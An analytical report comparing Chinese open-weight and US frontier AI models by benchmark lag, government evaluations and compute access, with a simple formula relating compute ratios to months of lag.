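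A lab that matches the first model of an era is still some way behind the frontier, because newer models have come out in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new leading model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days in the first era. At that rate, they would have released about three more leading models in the time Moonshot took to match Opus 4.5.

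Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work, which they attribute partly to the quality of the products Anthropic has built around it. They also say that developers can easily raise a model's scores on public benchmarks by training it on many tasks that closely resemble the test.

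### Public and private tests

If developers tune their models to public tests, the models should do worse on private ones. An independent comparison from 2026 checked this with nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. After July 2024, the lag was almost the same when only Chinese open models were counted. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown.

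This method has weaknesses, several of which make the private lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. A few "private" tests may also not have been fully private for the closed models, because OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have sent some of the ARC puzzles through the American labs' interfaces. Another weakness is that some of the older scores come from the developers themselves.

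The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoids the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running the models itself. Its early evaluations did not estimate the lag in months. In September 2025, it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones. That November, it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the leading models (CAISI, 2025).

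In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its method is similar to the ECI's but simpler, because it gives each question its own difficulty but not its own slope. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about fourteen times the odds. If V4 Pro solved half of a set of equally hard tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of them.

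On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But CAISI, which had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes from a handful of tests. On three tests drawn from high-school mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and the American models scored from 90% to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the same three models scored 46%, 63% and 79%.

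CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in July. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

CAISI's numbers should be read with some caution because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip export controls, and because outsiders cannot rerun its unpublished tests. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks, which had no connection to the department, found a lag at least as long on private tests.

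The gap on Epoch AI's narrower tests falls in between. Its furniture test measures how well models reason about assembly from photographs of three IKEA builds. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open models trailed by about seven months.

Computer security has been scrutinized most closely because governments worry about it most. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow skills, the open model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a network, GLM-5.2 was further behind, and its nearest match was Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

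When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it had almost caught up with American AI. In October, Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind on a version of its index built from security tests. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

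### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and by far the largest open-weight model at the time. It was also the strongest evidence yet for the claim that China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous seven weeks.

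The choice of benchmarks helped Kimi K3's results. Twelve tested vision, twelve tested agents, eight tested programming, and only three tested knowledge and reasoning. None covered computer security, biology, very long documents or demanding mathematics. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

On Artificial Analysis's general index, where K3 ranked third, scaling01 measured a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using trend lines. But agent tasks and short programming problems, K3's strongest areas, make up 58% of the index's weight. K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing fast low-level code for AI chips.

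K3 did less well in Epoch AI's first results. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, using the benchmarks available in the first days. That score was between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The lag was 6.1 months when measured by trend lines.

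The same split appears in the two leading Chinese releases before K3. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated their lags on the Artificial Analysis index, counting from when a closed model first reached the same score.

| Model | Measure | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI) | About 8 months |
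| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

K3's score on AA-Briefcase is strong evidence against the view that its good results come from tuning to public tests, perhaps with help from distillation. AA-Briefcase is a set of realistic office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps private. The model has to work through thousands of files to produce a spreadsheet or a similar document. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 1,543 for K3, second only to Fable 5's 1,574 and 727 points above Kimi K2.6. Moonshot can't have trained on those tasks. It may well have trained on similar ones, but in that case K3 has still learned to do that kind of work.

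How far K3 trails the frontier depends partly on the kind of ability tested and partly on whether the test is secret. K3 was close to the frontier in agent work and programming, months behind in research-level mathematics, and well behind in cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never took full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries. These results are preliminary and rest on few tests.

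The time and money K3 needs to get its results are another reason for caution. It took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run there than Opus 4.8. On the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 cost $0.94 per task, less than Opus 4.8 ($1.80) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04). It also used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6. But GLM-5.2 cost only $0.32 per task, so part of Moonshot's improvement came from using a bigger, more expensive model. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3* and adds that K3's preliminary ECI lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend. If that score holds up, K3 was roughly what one would have expected from China in July 2026, though its closeness to the frontier on agent tasks was surprising.

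### Models held back before release

All these lags are measured between public releases, but labs finish models well before they release them. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release, the lag between finished models exceeds the measured lag by the difference between the two waits. For example, if American labs wait four months and Chinese labs wait one, a measured lag of five months means a lag of eight months between finished models.

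US labs sometimes wait months to release a model after they finish training it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4. They estimate that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. They raise these cases to answer the objection that safety testing in the US makes the recent catch-up times look too short. US labs were already holding models back in 2023, so these delays can't easily explain why catch-up times have fallen since. Two examples are too few to establish a trend in the delays, but they suggest that the true lag has been longer than the measured one all along.

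Mythos Preview shows how much an unreleased model can widen the gap. Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February, six weeks before its release to partners. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, based on Anthropic's own figures. At the end of February, the best public American model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, and the best Chinese one was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, about eight points behind. If the staff version of Mythos Preview was as good as the one released to partners, Kimi K2.5 was about thirteen points behind the best American model.

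Counting Mythos Preview does not change K3's backward lag, because American labs had already publicly passed K3's level by early February. It does lengthen the forward lag, because Chinese labs have further to go to catch up. Chinese labs may also be holding models back, but much less is known about how long they wait. Scaling01 guesses that the extra safety testing in the US adds about a month to the lag.

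### Against the American models of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had a record ECI of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it the following week. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 is more than 18 points lower. The US frontier had passed K3's level about nine months earlier.

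This comparison overstates the gap, because Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro by then. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models have improved by about 14 ECI points a year. If K3.1 Pro, released in late October, kept to that trend, it would score about 159. The first publicly available American model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, in April. By this rough estimate, K3.1 Pro would have been six or seven months and about 15 points behind when Fable 5.2 came out.

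On this estimate, the gap in points had almost doubled since the spring, while the lag in months was about the same as Epoch AI's stricter figure for early 2026. The gap in points grew because the American frontier had sped up, as in the worked example, gaining about 18 points between early February and early November. The estimate could easily be wrong by several points, since K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further and may not follow a trend based on new models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

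The Chinese model K3.1 Pro again came closer to the American models in agent tests. It beat or nearly matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at command-line tasks, but these were not the best American models by mid-November.

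## How much more compute US labs have, and the lag it predicts

A lag of four to seven months may be surprisingly short for labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute, or it may be about what one should expect. That depends on how large the compute gap is and how fast frontier models improve.

### Compute access, lab by lab

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP estimate that the top five US labs have access to ten times as much compute, on average, as the top five Chinese labs, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. For the two countries as a whole, they put the ratio at about 11 when counting chips by location and 8.1 when counting by the nationality of the user. The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

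Adding up different chips requires a common unit. A B300 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia B300, a chip from 2025. Many estimates instead use H100 equivalents (H100e), based on the older H100. According to the specifications in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a B300 does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million H100e is roughly 400,000 B300 equivalents.

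Both units leave out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read a model's parameters from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chip has to read the active parameters again for every new token. Measured by bandwidth, Pilz and Khan's ratio for the top five labs falls from 10 to 6.2. One likely reason is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with low arithmetic speed but high bandwidth. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Reinforcement learning also involves generating a lot of text, so the lower ratio may be relevant to training as well as to serving users.

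The American side is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
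| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the firmest because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this into a number of chips and gets a similar number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because, although both own more chips than OpenAI rents, they also use them to recommend videos and posts, and Google rents many to other companies.

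The five labs average about 1.2 million H100e. If the tenfold ratio already held at the end of 2025, the top five Chinese labs averaged about 120,000.

The compute of individual Chinese labs is much harder to estimate. In the unverified transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips. If these were as fast as H100s, OpenAI had almost 90 times as much compute, but accounts of the same meeting put the American advantage at ten or twenty times. Liang may have meant only the chips DeepSeek uses for training, or the transcription software may have garbled the number. ByteDance, whose Seed team develops the Doubao models, probably has far more compute than DeepSeek. It is the main customer of a huge data centre project in Johor, Malaysia.

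Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national compute ratio at nine to one, but the ratio between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. The lower ratio would make more sense if the counterpart were one of China's largest users of compute rather than a startup like DeepSeek or Moonshot. "Ten times" is therefore a reasonable average, but the ratio for any particular pair of labs could be from about three to several dozen.

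### Where Chinese labs get their compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips available to Chinese users, source by source.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
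| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated the total from how much compute Chinese models need, rather than from the supply of chips, and got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

US export controls determined which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could legally buy. They could buy the A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the chips they were based on but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government restricted those a year later, but RAND says the loophole that allowed these sales enabled DeepSeek's rise. Nvidia continued to sell the H20 to Chinese companies until April 2025.

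The smuggling estimate is much less certain. ChinaTalk's simulation initially suggested that smugglers brought 240,000 H100e into China in 2025. That estimate rose to 312,000 after news of a single case, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain source. Many are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have been able to use the newest Nvidia models without importing them, though a US rule of November 2026 now restricts this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This objection seems weak, because the heavy traffic during a training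 run is between chips in the same building. As one reader replied to ChinaTalk, restrictions on taking Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Huawei accounts for about three quarters of the computing power of Chinese chips, but many of its chips are only partly Chinese. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies after the controls took effect. RAND puts the computing power of these illicit chips at about a million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's figure for all of Huawei's chips. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, has struggled to replace this supply. In mid-2025, fewer than half the chips it made at the relevant level of technology worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

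A Huawei chip is also less useful to a lab than its specifications suggest. Developers complain that its software crashes often and is poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips to serve users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. China's total compute therefore overstates how much its labs can easily use for training.

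By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much AI compute as China, and not all of that is American. Other estimates give the US seven to nine times as much as China, close to Pilz and Khan's figure when compute is counted by user. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This agrees with ChinaTalk's figures if rented chips are excluded, since China then has about 1.8 million H100e and OpenAI had 1.7 million.

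The ratio could change quickly, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimates that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China would. If Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China freely, the US would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

### What the labs spend

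Spending offers a rough check on the chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, the total appears to come from press reports of company projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. Their published figures cover only part of the year, but at the same rate their full-year spending would still be far lower than Anthropic's.

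MiniMax and Zhipu are small, and China's technology giants can afford more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Much of this spending pays for data centres that serve other companies, so it is a better measure of the two countries' computing industries than of their labs.

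The American labs' compute is also growing quickly. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because newer chips also provide more computing power per dollar, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have had to quadruple its own each year to stay at a tenth.

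### The compute behind a single model

The gap in training compute between US and Chinese flagship models has generally been smaller than the gap in the labs' access to compute. Epoch AI finds that the training gap has grown, but not dramatically. A lab with few chips can concentrate them on one model, while the leading labs also use theirs for experiments and for serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

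A Chinese lab could train a large model quickly if it concentrated its chips on a single run. An H100 can theoretically do 989 trillion operations per second, and perhaps 30% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about eight days to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. A lab with 120,000 H100s could do 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in three months if it stopped everything else. That is more than half the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which is the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI.

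Chinese labs don't seem to have used as much training compute as xAI did for Grok 4. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so by the rule C ≈ 6ND, it would have needed about 800 trillion training tokens to match Grok 4's compute, more than forty times as many as Qwen2.5 was trained on. Unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of compute for reinforcement learning, it used far less than xAI. Grok 4 is a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model requires, though, because Epoch AI suspects that it was inefficient for its size. The best models in either country are not always the ones trained with the most compute.

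Open-weight labs also need less compute for serving, because other companies run their models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these models run on American cloud infrastructure. Suppose a US lab uses half of its compute to serve customers, while a Chinese lab with a tenth as much compute uses only a fifth. The US lab then has about six times as much compute for research and training, rather than ten times. This wouldn't help ByteDance, which keeps its flagship models closed and has to serve Doubao's users itself. According to Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of a week's visit to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, more than half of China's AI compute goes to serving consumers and businesses.

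### The lag that compute alone would cause

A lab's progress depends on its compute efficiency as well as its training compute, so researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute. If a lab trains with five times as much compute as last year and gets three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute is now E and grows by a factor of g each year. Then t years ago it was E / gᵗ. A follower with the same methods but R times less compute has E / R today. The lag is the number of years since the leader was at the follower's level, so the two amounts must be equal:

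gᵗ = R, and therefore t = ln(R) / ln(g)

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and many estimates put efficiency growth at around threefold a year, so g is about 12. With R = 10, t is ln(10) / ln(12), or 0.93 years. A tenfold shortage of compute should therefore put Chinese labs about 11 months behind. The predicted lag is less than a year because the frontier gains more than tenfold in a year.

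The formula also works in reverse. A lag of four months corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 12^(4/12), or 2.3, and a lag of seven months to 12^(7/12), or 4.3. The actual compute ratio is about ten, so better methods, better data and distillation must together make up the remaining factor of between 2.3 and 4.4 for Chinese labs.

### How fast the frontier moves

The weakest input is g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than OpenAI's total compute grew in 2024 and 2025. Efficiency growth is far less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates that include 2.5 times a year for image recognition, 2.7 for pretraining language models, and 3.2 for the cost of running open-weight models at fixed performance. The *International AI Safety Report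 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The table shows the lag in months that each combination predicts. The last column gives the unexplained factor for R = 10 and a measured lag of four to seven months. The larger factor corresponds to the shorter lag.

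| Yearly growth in compute × efficiency | g | Lag if R = 6 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 18 | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 3.0–5.0 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 2.3–4.4 |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 2.1–4.1 |
| 5 × 6 | 30 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1.4–3.2 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1.0–2.7 |

The predicted lag is not very sensitive to either input, because both enter as logarithms. Almost every combination of inputs gives a lag of between half a year and a year and a half. The unexplained factor is much more sensitive. With g = 12, it is 1.4 to 2.6 if US labs have six times as much compute and 4.2 to 7.9 if they have eighteen times as much.

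If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold compute gap predicts a lag of seven months. That matches the average lag Epoch AI measured for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, and would mean that Chinese labs get no more out of their compute than American labs do. If the US advantage were only sixfold, Chinese labs would be getting less. A tenfold gap alone could hardly produce a lag as short as four months, because efficiency would have to grow about 200-fold a year.

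Some evidence favors the higher values of g. The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Estimates based on older models miss whatever caused this faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match earlier ones with less training compute. It finds a median reduction of about ten times a year, although individual cases range from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. However, training compute may no longer be growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025 and notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. If training compute had stopped growing and efficiency grew tenfold a year, g would be 10 and the predicted lag would be one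 year.

A more basic problem is that some efficiency estimates already include what followers learn from leaders. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. With efficiency growing sixtyfold and compute fivefold a year, the formula predicts a lag of just under five months, and the unexplained factor nearly disappears. But part of that sixtyfold gain may come from distillation, which a follower can use only because the leader's model exists. If it does, including it in g hides the followers' advantage, and the close match doesn't show that they have none. One commenter on the post thinks sixty is too high and three, the usual figure for pretraining, is too low.

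### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that R is constant. If the US lead in compute has been growing, the leader's growth rate still gives the backward lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This is the lag that the benchmarks measure. The forward lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, depends on the follower's growth rate and would be longer.

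The estimate also assumes that the ratio of training compute equals the ratio of compute access. This overstates the predicted lag if Chinese labs put a larger share of their chips into flagship models than US labs do. For example, if US flagships use only four times as much training compute, the predicted lag with g = 12 is under seven months, and compute alone would explain all or nearly all of the observed lag. But using the flagship ratio may understate Chinese labs' disadvantage, because labs find better methods through experiments, which are limited by the full gap in compute access.

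Another assumption is that an improvement helps large and small training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements, including the switch to the network design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. If recent improvements work the same way, a lab with ten times the compute has more than ten times the effective compute, which makes the predicted lag longer and the unexplained factor larger.

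The formula predicts the lag between finished models, not between releases. If US labs hold their finished models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the lag between finished models is longer than the lag between releases, and the unexplained factor is smaller.

Others find a much larger unexplained factor because they treat efficiency differently. Huxiu's article says that China has an eighth of America's compute and that scaling laws should put its models more than two years behind. Since the actual lag is six to eight months, it concludes that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. But an eightfold gap amounts to two years only if the frontier grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, which is roughly how fast the stock of chips grows and leaves out the efficiency gains that both countries share. With g = 12, which includes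 those gains, the same gap predicts a lag of ten months, and the unexplained factor falls to between 1.5 and 2.3.

The gap between the predicted and reported lag is even smaller with Dan Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency. He gives the US seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months, and the formula predicts nine months. Compute alone may explain DeepSeek's lag, if the account of Liang's meeting is accurate. That account puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute, and the formula predicts 14 months for that ratio.

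## How well compute predicts performance across developers

The lag formula treats all labs as equally good at turning compute into capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), three researchers at MIT, tested this assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in test scores is associated with training compute, release date and developer, respectively. "Secret sauce" refers to methods, data or skill that one developer has and others lack.

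They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it. Their data show that a model with a thousand times another's compute will almost always be better, but provide much less evidence about a tenfold gap.

### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the models are open ones from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025. For each model, Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute C with the 6ND rule and fitted this equation, where y is the adjusted score:

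ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can take any value, while the score must stay between 0% and 100%. "Period" is a bonus for models released later, "developer" is a bonus for each major company, and the remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so with ten times the compute it would have odds of 2.2 to 1 and score about 69%. A model at 80% would rise to about 90%.

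The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the model scoring 50% might rise to anywhere between about 60% and 76%. The sample contains less information than its size suggests, because 770 of the models derive from 211 base models, and versions of one base have nearly the same compute. The coefficient also seems to depend on model size. It is 0.47 among the 61 largest models from major developers, which would lift a score of 50% to 61%, and 1.10 among their 61 smaller models.

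### What explains the differences

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds. The developer explains 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% to the individual model. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

The period, developer and model effects are easier to understand as multiples of compute. Models from the last period did as well as models from the first period that used 7.5 times as much compute. That is a gain of roughly 3.5 times a year, close to the three estimates of about three to four times a year collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But the whole gain came between the first and middle periods, so it is a weak basis for an annual rate.

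The developer effects are larger. Each figure below shows how much more a company gets from its compute than a small developer does. The paper states the figures for DeepSeek and Microsoft, and the others are calculated from its coefficients.

| Developer | Compute multiplier | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI (China) | 23 | Yes |
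| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

The table's estimates for the leading labs are too imprecise to rank them. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to more than 500. DeepSeek comes last, but its figure is probably too low because of how the study counted its compute. Its position is therefore weak evidence against the idea that scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient.

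Models from the same developer differ in compute efficiency almost as much as developers do. After controlling for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one job may do badly on a general test. Some also comes from luck and experimentation.

### Why compute matters more at the top

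The 32% measures variation among all the models. For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring model in a period and added up the terms of the equation that produce its score. Compute accounted for 77% of the total for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

Compute dominates here because it grew far more than any other factor. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5. The score depends on the logarithms of these factors, which are 3.7 tenfold steps for compute and 0.9 for shared progress. Top models also tend to come from developers that already have good methods, so compute is the main remaining difference.

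Below the frontier, the study holds the score fixed and looks for the model that reaches it with the least compute. Among major developers, passing 15% on the adjusted test took 10²³·¹ operations in January 2023, with Google's Flan-UL2, and later 10²¹·⁴, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a fiftieth as much. If small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold. Because the score is fixed, the whole reduction counts as a gain in efficiency. The contrast between the frontier and the rest is therefore partly a result of how the two comparisons are set up.

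Some of the efficiency of small models also comes from large ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text that larger models had written. The study counts only the compute that went into the small model. A lab without access to a large model, its own or another developer's, could not have used either method.

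The effects of compute and shared progress are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for to two changes that bring greater benefits in larger training runs. A regression on release dates would attribute such gains to the passage of time, even though realising them required growing compute. Mertens and colleagues checked for this by letting the compute slope vary between periods. The slope rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

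### The two models at the top

The frontier result leans heavily on Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and there are problems with both.

Starting from Llama 2 exaggerates how much compute at the frontier grew, because Llama 2 was never a frontier model. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was far better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 25 times Llama 2's compute.

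OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size when it released the model in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so any estimate of its training compute is a guess. The model was certainly large. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that it cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. OpenAI's chief system architect said that no single cluster had enough compute to train it.

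Mertens and colleagues put the model's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times that of the largest run Epoch AI knows of. Their figure is based on estimates by Alan D. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who did not co-author the study.

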